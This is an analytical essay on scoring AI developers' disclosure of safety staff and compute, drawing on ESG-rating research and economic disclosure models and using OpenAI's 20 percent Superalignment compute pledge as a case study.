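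*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that the more a company disclosed, the more its sustainability ratings differed. The paper compared ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, again using Bloomberg's score to measure disclosure.

The same was true when each company was compared with itself over time. The study also used laws and stock exchange rules that made ESG reporting compulsory in different countries at different times. After these rules were introduced, ratings of the affected companies diverged more than ratings of companies elsewhere. This is better evidence of cause and effect, because companies did not choose the timing.

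Their explanation is that if a company says nothing about an important issue that most of its industry reports on, raters probably all give it a bad mark, and if few companies report on the issue, raters probably all assume the industry average. These two rules correspond roughly to the zero rule and the average rule in the earlier example of three developers. Once the company publishes a figure, such as how many working days its staff lose to injuries, each rater has to decide whether the number is good, and raters decide differently.

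This explanation is plausible, but Christensen and colleagues infer it from the pattern of ratings, because the agencies keep much of their method secret. The link between disclosure and disagreement came mainly from environmental and social ratings, which Christensen and colleagues attribute to a stronger consensus on what good governance is. That fits poorly with the data of Berg and colleagues, in which raters agreed least about governance. The average correlation between two agencies' governance ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental ratings (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship).

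Agreement between raters about a company that discloses little is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both put DeepSeek near the bottom. Both may be correct, but they could also agree because they marked DeepSeek down for the same missing documents. If DeepSeek published a full account of its safety work, the two might start to disagree, but readers would still know more.

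Berg and colleagues measured where the disagreement comes from. They obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings of six agencies and sorted them into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then estimated how much each agency's overall rating depended on each category, which let them divide the differences among 924 companies' ratings into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
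|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers lobbying, another doesn't | 38% |
| Weight | Two agencies cover the same categories but value them differently | 6% |

Overall sustainability ratings from two agencies had an average correlation of 0.54, while credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, correlate at 0.99. Giving every agency the same weights would have removed very little of the disagreement. People argue about the weights that AI scorecards publish, but these results suggest that differences in how scorers judge each item deserve more attention than the weights.

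Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, where an agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in the others. Even after they allowed for the company and the category, this effect accounted for 15 percent of the variation in category scores. Something similar could have happened in the AI Safety Index, where no company beat Anthropic in any of the six domains. Anthropic may be better in all of them, but readers can't test for a halo because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

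Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores still contain useful information, particularly about how they relate to stock returns. They oppose standardizing the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. Berg (2025) does favour standard disclosures by companies, which would give raters comparable facts to start from and leave them free to disagree about those facts.

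### Bloomberg's separate score for disclosure

Much of this research was possible because Bloomberg, the financial data company, scored disclosure separately. The score measures how much ESG information a company publishes, not its conduct. Two power companies that published the same figures would receive the same score even if one emitted ten times as much carbon as the other.

An investor can compare that score with a performance rating from another source. A high disclosure score with a poor performance rating suggests that the company is candid about bad results. If the disclosure score is low, the performance rating may be based on guesses. Averaging the two would hide this information, as the half-and-half rule did for developer A in the earlier example.

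A separate disclosure score also lets outsiders audit other ratings. Raghunandan and Rajgopal needed a measure of disclosure that excluded performance to show that KLD and Asset4 scores rose with disclosure.

The name of the Bloomberg ESG disclosure score can mislead readers. Even in a paper for accounting scholars, Raghunandan and Rajgopal felt the need to point out that the score "is not an ESG score in the typical sense". A less specialized reader could easily take a high score as evidence that a company behaves responsibly. Another weakness is that the score counts how much a company says, and a long report can omit the most important figure.

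### CDP's four levels

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, scores disclosure and performance on one scale, giving credit for disclosure first and then for performance. It sends companies, cities and regions an annual questionnaire about their effects on the environment. According to CDP's *FAQs*, more than 23,000 organisations answered in 2025.

Companies that complete the full questionnaire can reach four levels:

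| Level | Grades | What CDP looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | D-, D | Complete answers |
| Awareness | C-, C | An understanding of how environmental issues relate to the business |
| Management | B-, B | Evidence of action |
| Leadership | A-, A | Best practice |

Under the rules for 2026, CDP assesses every response for disclosure first. To move up a level, a company needs a minimum score and must meet a list of essential criteria. If it misses either, it stays at its current level, however well it does elsewhere. So a company can't make up for incomplete answers with an excellent climate plan, and it needs evidence that it has acted to get a B, even if its answers are complete.

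CDP used to score companies only for disclosing their effects on the climate and later added credit for action. S&P Global has made a similar change to individual questions in its sustainability assessment. S&P Global's *How to access and interpret your CSA results* explains that a question may at first reward a company for providing numbers. Once several years of data exist, the score may also depend on the trend or on whether the numbers meet a threshold.

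CDP used to give an F to companies that didn't respond to it. In 2024 this applied to any company that investors had asked to respond through CDP. CDP explained that an F meant it had too little information to evaluate the company and was "not a reflection of a company’s environmental stewardship". That explanation was sound, but on a scale where A is best and D is poor, most people would read an F as worse than a D.

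The 2026 guide no longer mentions an F. CDP now marks these companies "Did not disclose", which is harder to mistake for a judgement of their conduct. The F still appears elsewhere, such as in an undated guide from BSI, the British standards body, which says companies typically get one for not disclosing. However, CDP's new label doesn't distinguish companies that ignored the request from those that answered but gave too little information to score.

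The higher levels depend on disclosure as well. CDP generally scores only what a company writes in its response and ignores links and attachments unless its rules allow them. It says the overall score reflects the quality and maturity of disclosure, not absolute environmental performance, so a company with very high emissions could earn an A by reporting good plans and strong management. CDP's levels therefore separate companies that only disclose information from companies that also report acting on it.

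Members of CDP's Reporter Services programme can have CDP review a draft before they submit it. This probably improves the data, but it could also give members higher scores than companies that have equally good practices but don't get this help.

### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

The ESG studies are most useful for AI scorecards as evidence about how raters behave. Raters in both fields rely heavily on what companies publish, decide how to score items a company doesn't disclose, and combine different kinds of items into one result. ESG raters had large budgets, and the three agencies that Christensen and colleagues studied each had more than 150 analysts. Scores still rose with disclosure at the agencies where Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested this. A small nonprofit that grades AI developers has no obvious way to avoid the same tendency.

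The available AI results are consistent with openness raising safety grades but can't confirm it. Five American developers appear in both the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and the 2026 AI Safety Index: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. They rank in the same order in both, except that Google and OpenAI swap places. Five companies in random order would match at least that closely about one time in 24, so chance is not the most likely explanation. Openness could have raised the safety grades, or developers with better safety practices could also be more open.

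Raghunandan and Rajgopal could separate these possibilities because they had an outside record of bad conduct, Violation Tracker. There is no equivalent for AI developers' safety resources. Government agencies penalize companies for unsafe factories, but none of the scorecards described earlier could draw on official penalties for understaffed safety teams. Outside testers can observe how a model behaves, but not how many people worked on making it safe.

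The small number of AI developers makes any test weak. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 with nine companies, compared with about 0.06 with 924. ESG researchers can also control for size, country and business model at the same time, but nine companies are too few for that. Following the same developers for years would help, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index kept only nine of its indicators unchanged in 2025.

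Emissions also have agreed units. Companies report tonnes of carbon dioxide in three categories: direct emissions, emissions from purchased energy such as electricity, and other indirect emissions. Safety staff have no agreed definition, so Z.ai's two survey answers can't be compared. A common definition would make headcounts comparable, but scorers could still ignore them. ESG raters had emissions figures in standard units, yet in Raghunandan and Rajgopal's study, companies gained from publishing their figures and not from lowering them.

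Outsiders can also check or estimate emissions more easily than AI labs' safety resources. According to CarbonStop, a company that sells carbon accounting services, businesses that submit verified emissions to CDP in 2026 must identify the verifier, its method and the standard it followed. Trucost estimates emissions for companies that don't disclose them. Only 20 percent of the companies in its North American database disclose voluntarily, so most of its figures there are estimates. Such estimates are feasible for a cement maker because cement makers burn fuel in much the same way. An estimate of DeepSeek's safety staff would rest on little data, because so few developers disclose a headcount.

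The most important difference is that emissions are themselves a harm, while safety staff are only a means of preventing one. A climate rating has to include emissions because they are what it is supposed to measure, but an AI scorecard could leave out headcount and still be roughly right about safety if it had good evidence on how models behave and how well their safeguards work. A closer ESG parallel to safety headcount would be the size of a company's environmental department, which few investors would accept as a substitute for emissions data.

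This difference might make AI scorecards less prone to disagreement. The 2022 version of *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* found that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. A safety headcount is closer to a policy than to an outcome, so scorers who had the number might agree on it fairly easily. They could still disagree about how much the safety staff improve safety.

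## How scoring rules change what developers disclose and spend

ESG scores rose when companies published their emissions, whatever the figures were, so a company that understood the scoring had a reason to publish. AI developers can also respond to scorecards, and their response depends on the score they get for publishing nothing, what they would lose by publishing, and how much of the score depends on the published figure. Economists have studied companies' decisions to disclose since the early 1980s, and their models are simple enough to apply to a scorecard.

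### Why silence can unravel

Suppose five developers have 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent of their technical staff on safety. None has published its share. Readers know the five figures but not which developer each belongs to, so they assume every silent developer has the average share of the silent group. That average is 6 percent, so the developer with 10 percent gains by publishing. The remaining four average 5 percent, so the developer with 8 percent publishes too. The average then drops to 4 percent, and the developer with 6 percent publishes. That leaves an average of 3 percent, so the developer with 4 percent publishes as well. The last developer gains nothing from staying silent, because readers can work out that its share is 2 percent.

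Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

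On this reasoning, readers should take Z.ai's answer of "10+" safety staff to mean ten. That is probably too strict, since the company may have given a round number, but the answer gives no reason to assume many more.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. That assumption holds for a survey question about team size, because a blank answer is easy to see.

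Milgrom also describes an outcome in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer wouldn't ignore precise information. But a scorecard can give precise information almost no weight. The AI Safety Index includes a question about team size but has no indicator for the answer, so a developer has little reason to expect a better grade for giving a number.

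In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Developers also have many facts to choose from, such as research papers, compute shares and headcounts, and few readers will study them all. If a developer publishes its safety compute but not its safety headcount, a sceptical reader might therefore suspect that the headcount is less impressive, though there are other possible explanations.

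### Adding a cost of disclosure

Most developers don't publish the size of their safety teams, so something must stop the unravelling. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, the cost of disclosure stops it. According to Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, this cost may come from producing and verifying the information or from competitors using it.

To apply this to a scorecard, let x be a developer's amount of safety resources on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that developers are spread evenly along the scale. Let c be the number of points of score a developer would give up to avoid publishing its figure.

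A developer that publishes ends up with x − c. One that stays silent receives the average of the silent group. The developers with the largest amounts gain most from publishing, so the silent group consists of everyone below some threshold t, and its average is t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so the lowest fifth of developers stay silent and each scores 0.10. A developer at 0.25 publishes because it keeps 0.15 after the cost, which is more than 0.10. A developer at 0.15 stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 0.05. If c is 0.5 or more, no developer gains by publishing, since even the best would keep no more than the average for all developers.

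*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports that Verrecchia later showed that the threshold for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise figure does a company more harm. An agreed definition of safety staff would make headcounts more precise, so it might persuade more developers to publish them, even if the cost of publishing stayed the same.

### Giving points for disclosure itself

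A scorecard can offset the cost by rewarding disclosure. The following extension of the model gives disclosure a weight of w and the amount a weight of 1 − w. A developer that publishes now gets w for doing so plus (1 − w)x for its amount, and pays c. A silent developer gets no points for disclosure and (1 − w)t/2 for its assumed amount. At the threshold the two are equal:

w + (1 − w)t − c = (1 − w)t/2

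Moving the terms with t to one side gives (1 − w)t/2 = c − w, and therefore:

t = 2(c − w)/(1 − w), when w is below c.

With c = 0.1 and w = 0, the threshold is 0.2, as before. Raising w to 0.1 lowers the threshold to zero, because the points for disclosure then equal its cost. A developer with no safety resources loses nothing by publishing, and every other developer gains.

The weight also changes how much a developer gains by increasing its safety resources. A developer that has published gets 1 − w points for each extra point of x, while a silent developer gets nothing for a small increase because nobody sees it.

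| Weight on disclosure (w), with c = 0.1 | Developers that stay silent | Reward per point of x after publishing | Average reward per point of x, all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average reward for raising x is highest when the weight on disclosure equals the cost of disclosing. Below that level, a little more weight leads more developers to disclose, and raising x then starts to earn them points. Above it, all developers already disclose, so additional weight only weakens the reward for raising x. In this model, a scorecard that gives half its points to disclosure uses five times the weight needed to get every developer to disclose, and nearly halves the reward for additional safety staff.

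A weight of 0.1 for disclosure is still a substantial reward. If a developer has 1,000 technical staff and the scorecard's target is 20 percent of them on safety, publishing the number of safety staff would earn as many points as adding about 22 of them.

Raising w from 0 to 0.1 also adds fairly little information, because only the fifth of developers with the fewest safety resources start disclosing, and the scorer's estimate for each of them was already within 0.1 of the true amount. The main benefit is that these developers can then raise their scores by adding safety resources.

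These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes truthful reports, but outsiders can't check a safety headcount, and if developers could lie without consequences, every one of them could claim the maximum. The model also assumes that all developers face the same cost and that the scorer knows how amounts are distributed, although real scorers have almost no headcounts to go on. Developers must also know how many points they would get, which is information the AI Safety Index doesn't provide. The exact optimum of w = c therefore can't be applied directly to a real scorecard. The more general result is that points for disclosure help up to the level at which reluctant developers publish, and do harm beyond it.

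### How the rule for silence changes the result

A scorer can't easily calculate the average for developers that don't disclose, so it may use a simpler rule. That rule changes the threshold for disclosure, even though the developers and the cost of publishing are the same.

| Amount score for a silent developer, with c = 0.1 | Silent when w = 0 | Silent when w = 0.1 | Smallest weight at which all publish |
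|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Average of the silent group | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Average of all developers (0.50) | 60% | 50% | 0.40 |

Scoring silence as zero gives developers the strongest incentive to disclose. The score is too low for any silent developer that has safety staff, but in this model few developers stay silent, and those that do all have small safety teams. The error is much larger when some developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than others, because a developer that has a large safety team but stays silent for a good reason also gets zero.

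Assigning silent developers the average of all developers protects those below the average, although it looks fairer. Without points for disclosure, only developers with x above 0.60 publish, and the scorer overestimates most of the rest. To get every developer to publish, the scorecard would have to give disclosure 40 percent of the points, which would leave a reward of only 0.60 per point of x.

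Christensen and colleagues suggest that ESG raters assume an industry average for missing data when few companies report on an issue. If scorers of AI developers did the same for missing headcounts, nondisclosure could persist, because few developers with small teams would publish theirs and the scorers would keep assuming the average.

### Why a developer with a large safety team might stay silent

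In the simple model, only developers with small amounts stay silent. If the silent group averaged 0.10, Developer B in the earlier example, with 150 safety staff and an amount score of 0.75, would stay silent only if its disclosure cost were above 0.65.

If disclosure costs vary between developers, B has less reason to publish. Suppose several other well-staffed developers have high costs and publish nothing, so that the silent group averages 0.40. B would then stay silent at any cost above 0.35. Each well-staffed developer that stays silent makes silence look less suspicious, which reduces the pressure on the others to publish.

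Disclosure can harm a developer by revealing its strategy. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a company's future cash flows. The number of people working on each safety problem could fit this definition, because it could show rivals which research a developer considers promising. A company-wide total reveals much less. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to refuse the breakdown by team requested in the AI Safety Index than to refuse a total.

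Smith explains that a company's incentive to share good news also depends on how competitors would react. The company has every reason to share news that discourages its rivals, but sharing news that encourages them to expand has a drawback. For example, a developer might find that its large safety team attracts business customers and not want competitors to copy it. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the company. In some outcomes of that model, companies disclose only moderate values, so the silent group contains both the worst and the best companies. A reader who assumes the worst about silent companies is then wrong about some of the strongest.

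A developer that already has a good grade may also have little to gain from disclosing. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index without giving a headcount. If reviewers assume that a developer's amount is 0.70 because it publishes a lot of safety research, and the true amount is 0.75, publishing the number would gain it at most 0.05, so with a cost of 0.1 it would stay silent. It would also stay silent if the true amount were 0.50, since publishing would lower its grade. Readers therefore can't infer from its silence whether its team is larger or smaller than they think.

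Some developers may have a standing policy of giving no numbers. Smith points out that a company in Verrecchia's model would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. Gains from good news offset losses from bad news, so disclosure doesn't change how investors value the company on average, but the company still pays the cost of disclosing. Likewise, when a scorecard gives disclosure no weight, the average amount score is 0.50 whether all, some or none of the developers publish. A developer that expects scorecards to ask for its headcount every six months could reasonably decide never to give it, even if this year's number is flattering.

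The model also can't easily explain why a developer would publish a bad number, as xAI did in 2025 when it reported four safety staff. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits for keeping quiet. xAI may have wanted credit for completing the survey, which counted toward its grade. Its later silence doesn't suggest a lasting commitment to candour.

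### Developers that don't have a figure

In 1985 Dye offered a different explanation for silence, which holds even if disclosure costs nothing. Some managers have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and hope others assume they have no information either.

Suppose a quarter of developers don't know how much of their staff time goes to safety, and the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and can publish their figure for free. Solving Smith's version of Dye's model for this case gives a threshold of one third, and developers with a figure below that stay silent. They make up a quarter of all developers, so half are silent in total. The silent developers with a figure average about 0.17 and those without one average 0.50, which gives the silent group an average of 0.33. A developer at 0.20 therefore gains 0.13 by staying silent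 and being judged by the group's average.

This explanation is plausible for full-time equivalents, because many engineers split their time between safety and other work, and a company may not record the split. It is less plausible for the number of people on a named safety team, since a developer that can list eight safety subteams and projects, as OpenAI did, can presumably count the people in them. Smith makes a similar point about profit forecasts, asking how a company could have no worthwhile information about its own earnings.

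The Foundation Model Transparency Index can give a developer the point for saying that it doesn't have the information. If this rule covered safety headcount, it would encourage some honest answers, but it would also let a developer with an embarrassing number earn the point by claiming not to have counted. As in Dye's model, this would be tempting because outsiders can't tell who has really never counted.

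### Whether people are sceptical enough of silence

Unravelling requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence, and experiments suggest that many don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders chose whether to disclose private information, and receivers then acted on the disclosure or the silence.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when withholding benefits the sender. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs both indicated that many were "insufficiently skeptical" about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback, so senders who withheld information were exploiting a mistake they had correctly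 anticipated.

A laboratory game is very different from the work of a company or a rating organisation, and professional scorers may be more suspicious than the game's receivers were. The AI Safety Index's reviewers, for example, were not naive about companies that published no tests for dangerous capabilities. But scorers of safety resources get almost no feedback to learn from, and ordinary readers of a ranking get even less. Hidden headcounts rarely become public, so a scorer who assumed 6 percent for a developer with 1 percent may never discover the error.

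Readers who are too trusting of silence could greatly reduce disclosure. Suppose they place a silent developer halfway between the true average of the silent group and the average of all developers. With c = 0.1 and no weight on disclosure, the threshold for disclosing rises from 0.20 to about 0.47, so nearly half of developers stay silent. Readers credit these developers with an average of 0.37, although their true average is 0.23. A weight equal to the cost is no longer enough to make every developer disclose, and a third remain silent. Full disclosure would need a weight of 0.28, almost three times the cost. Points for disclosure are therefore easier to justify when readers are too trusting, although the scorer could achieve the same result with less weight by treating silence more sceptically.

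### Moving effort to what a scorecard counts

In the disclosure models, each developer's safety resources are fixed. A developer can also respond to a scorecard by changing those resources or what it counts as safety resources.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied a related problem inside companies. They asked, among other things, why employers pay fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. Part of their answer is that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for the task an employer can measure draws effort away from the others. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, likewise describes employees who work harder on well-rewarded tasks and underperform on poorly rewarded ones.

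A scorecard that rewarded headcount could lead a developer to reorganize its safety work without doing more of it. In the earlier example, 30 product engineers each spend a third of their time on safety and don't appear in the headcount. Their employer could move ten of them to a new safety team full time and tell the other 20 to concentrate on their products. It would then get credit for ten people instead of none, but the total amount of safety work would stay the same. The products could become less safe if the engineers who build them no longer think about safety.

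Relabelling requires even less effort. Suppose disclosure has a weight of 0.1 and developer A has 20 safety staff out of 1,000, with a target of 20 percent. A scores 0.19. If it reclassifies 50 post-training engineers as safety staff, it reports 70 people and scores about 0.42, although nobody's work has changed. Hiring 50 safety researchers would also raise its score, but A would have to pay 50 more salaries.

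The post-training team is a likely candidate for relabelling, since Z.ai already included it in one of its survey answers. A scorecard that rewarded a high safety share of compute would similarly tempt developers to count research that helps safety and capability equally as safety work, although Anthropic chose to count it as capability work. These are predictions based on the incentives, not evidence that any developer has relabelled staff or compute to improve a grade.

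A developer can also raise its score by shrinking the denominator. If A moved 500 of its other technical staff to an outside contractor, its 20 safety staff would make up 4 percent of the remaining 500, and its amount score would double from 0.10 to 0.20. An index based on absolute numbers would avoid this problem but would favour the largest companies.

Relabelling complicates the earlier result about weights. Points for disclosure beyond those needed to offset its cost weaken the reward for raising x, which is a disadvantage if a higher x means more safety work. But they weaken the reward for relabelling by the same proportion. With a weight of 0.1 on disclosure, A gains about 0.23 by reclassifying 50 engineers, and with a weight of 0.5 it gains about 0.13. If a scorer can't distinguish new safety staff from new job titles, a strong reward for the reported number may do more harm than a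 weak one, which is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's reason for fixed wages.

How much effort shifts to scored work also depends on the developer's motives. Balmaceda finds that employers can limit this kind of gaming by narrowing jobs, and have less need to when workers are motivated by their own moral standards. Scorers can't redesign jobs at an AI company, but many safety staff there presumably care about safety for its own sake. They may keep doing safety work that earns no points, and object if their managers count a product team as a safety team. A developer that treats safety mainly as public relations has fewer such people, and a reward for headcount would probably distort its reported numbers the most.

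## Ways to grade openness and amount separately

A scorer who combines openness and amount in one number has to decide how many points a published headcount is worth. Grading them separately avoids that decision, and there are at least four ways to do it. The table applies these to the invented developers A, B and C, which have 20, 150 and 10 safety staff out of 1,000. Only A publishes its number. The target is still a safety share of 20 percent.

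| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | Openness 1, amount 0.10 | Openness 0, amount unknown | Openness 0, amount unknown |
| Disclosure as an entry condition | 0.10 | Not graded | Not graded |
| Range for silent developers | 0.10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Confidential check, published in three bands | Low | High | Low |

### What each design changes

With two separate scores, A's openness no longer hides its small team. If a leak revealed B's 150 people, B would rightly lead on amount with 0.75 but still score 0 for openness. Under the half-and-half rule, B stayed behind A even after a leak.

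The amount column still needs a rule for labs that don't disclose their amounts. If the scorer enters zeros for B and C, A comes first in both columns, and readers may think that two independent measures agree. The headline result also has to keep the two grades separate. The AI Safety Index has separate indicators for whistleblowing policy and practice, but then merges them into one letter grade for the domain.

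A scorecard can make disclosure an entry condition, like the lowest of CDP's levels, and grade only developers that disclose. Disclosure then earns no points itself, so A gets 0.10 and B would get 0.75 if it published. The condition can also specify what a developer must publish, such as full-time equivalents on named teams and the total number of technical staff. This would exclude Z.ai's "10+" but make the accepted figures comparable.

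The drawback is that only A appears in the table. C has little reason to disclose and be listed with a score of 0.05 if readers forget about missing developers, as they may forget that Mistral is missing from SaferAI's ratings. The scorer should list B and C next to A, with a label such as "did not disclose".

Outside evidence can narrow the range for a silent developer. Suppose the scorer concludes from B's research papers and staff pages that at least 60 people there work full time on safety. That is 6 percent of technical staff, so B's range becomes 0.30 to 1. The whole range is above A's 0.10, so the scorer can rank B above A without knowing B's exact headcount. If the same search found three people at C, C's range would be 0.015 to 1, which still overlaps with B's, because C could have a tiny team or a large one that publishes nothing.

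Ranges are also easy to misuse. A journalist who wanted a single number might take the midpoint, which would give C about 0.51 and put it well above A. Sorting by the lower end avoids rewarding nondisclosure, but it ranks A above any developer that discloses nothing and leaves no public trace of its safety staff.

Only the confidential check distinguishes B from C. An independent checker looks at each developer's staff records and publishes a grade but not the figures behind it. The grade has to be coarse, because anyone who knew that B scored exactly 0.75 could multiply that by the 20 percent target and B's 1,000 staff to get 150 safety staff. With three equal bands, "high" means at least 134 safety staff and "low" means at most 66. Readers learn that B's team is at least twice as large as C's, but not that A's team is larger than C's, because A and C are both in the low band. Narrower bands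 would separate A from C but reveal more about the size of each team.

This design also reduces the downside of disclosure, which kept developers silent in the earlier model. B can get credit for its team without showing rivals how it divides the work. C can still refuse to disclose, but it can no longer use protecting its strategy as an excuse.

A similar arrangement already exists for AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six there for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally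 attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. On the same terms, a checker of safety resources could publish "high" for B, withhold the 150 and name any developer that refused to confirm its figures.

The checker would depend on the developer's cooperation, which even legal powers don't guarantee. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about security incidents with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations, and they don't concern staffing. But if a state prosecutor has trouble getting records, a nonprofit that publishes a scorecard is unlikely to do better with a developer that resists.

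### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI's best-known promise of safety resources is a good test of the four designs because outsiders later learned something about what happened to it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, as its main research bet on the problem, and expected many other teams to contribute.

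Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited six anonymous sources who said the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and staff could request more in between, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

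It is less clear than these accounts suggest whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could mean 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. A team that got 5 percent in its first year would have been far short under the first reading but on schedule under the second.

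daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives the only available estimate of the actual amount, putting the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute. If that refers to the same total as the pledge, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was owed under the strictest reading, and between a fifth and two fifths under the even one. Under the loosest reading it got all it was owed, but OpenAI is unlikely to have planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, since it disbanded its main team in the first. OpenAI had also promised the compute to a research problem and not to one team, so work elsewhere in the company could count.

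Another weakness was that OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured, and the pledge covered only what it had by July 2023. If it set aside a fifth of that compute and its total then doubled every year, the reserved share would fall to 10 percent of the total after one year and 5 percent after two, even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

| Design | July 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | No figure for current safety compute, amount unknown | The same, unless the scorer accepts press reports |
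| Disclosure as an entry condition | Not graded | Not graded |
| Range for silent developers | Anything from 0 to 100 percent | Well below 20 percent for the Superalignment team, still unknown for the whole company |
| Confidential check | A promise with no agreed way to measure it | The team's allocation compared with the promise, without the number of chips |

The entry condition would have kept readers from mistaking the pledge for an amount, but it would not have revealed the shortfall. Two separate scores would also have missed it if the scorer accepted only company disclosures, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. Of the three public designs, only the range routinely uses press reports, and even then the anonymous sources knew about only one team.

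The confidential check would have been most useful at the start. A checker who asked in 2023 how OpenAI planned to count the 20 percent would have found the gap that Kahn's source described, and OpenAI could have fixed it before the team began asking for chips. By May 2024 the checker could have looked at several quarterly budgets and reported whether other teams had made up the difference.

### Promised, disclosed and delivered

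None of these designs works if the scorer counts a promise as resources the lab already has. Soon after the announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 14*, a newsletter for general readers, described the new team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The phrase left out that the 20 percent applied to compute secured by a certain date, that OpenAI would spread it over four years, and that other teams would share the work. A scorer who made the same mistake on a scale where 20 percent earns full marks would have given OpenAI full marks for compute on the day it announced the team.

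A scorecard therefore needs three entries for each resource, each with its own date and source. OpenAI's would have looked like this in May 2024:

| Entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 20 percent of compute secured by July 2023, over four years, for superintelligence alignment | OpenAI |
| Disclosed | No figure | OpenAI |
| Delivered | Far below 20 percent for the main team, total unknown | Anonymous sources, in the press |

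A developer can keep a promise without publishing anything about it, or publish a figure that later turns out to be false. With separate entries, the scorer can correct one without changing the others. The promise should also stay on the page until it expires (July 2027 for OpenAI), because a company has little reason to remind people of a pledge it has stopped following.

The three entries also help a scorer deal with claims that sound like figures. In 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the alignment team was among the "largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). That may well be true, and it is evidence against the idea that OpenAI gave up on alignment when it disbanded Superalignment. But a scorer couldn't use it to fill in any of the entries, because the team could rank near the top with 2 percent of the company's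 compute or with 20, depending on how many programs there are.

In a 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute also called the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the companies' leaders sounded more reassuring than their commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified.

### What should earn full marks

An amount score also needs a level that earns full marks. A less arbitrary choice than the 20 percent set for A, B and C would be one third of AI research and development budgets, the share Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024.

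If the target is one third, A's score falls from 0.10 to 0.06, B's from 0.75 to 0.45 and C's from 0.05 to 0.03. The order stays the same, but B now looks mediocre. Anthropic gave safety 6 percent of its research compute in its sample week in July 2026, which would score 0.18. It would need more than five times that share to get full marks.

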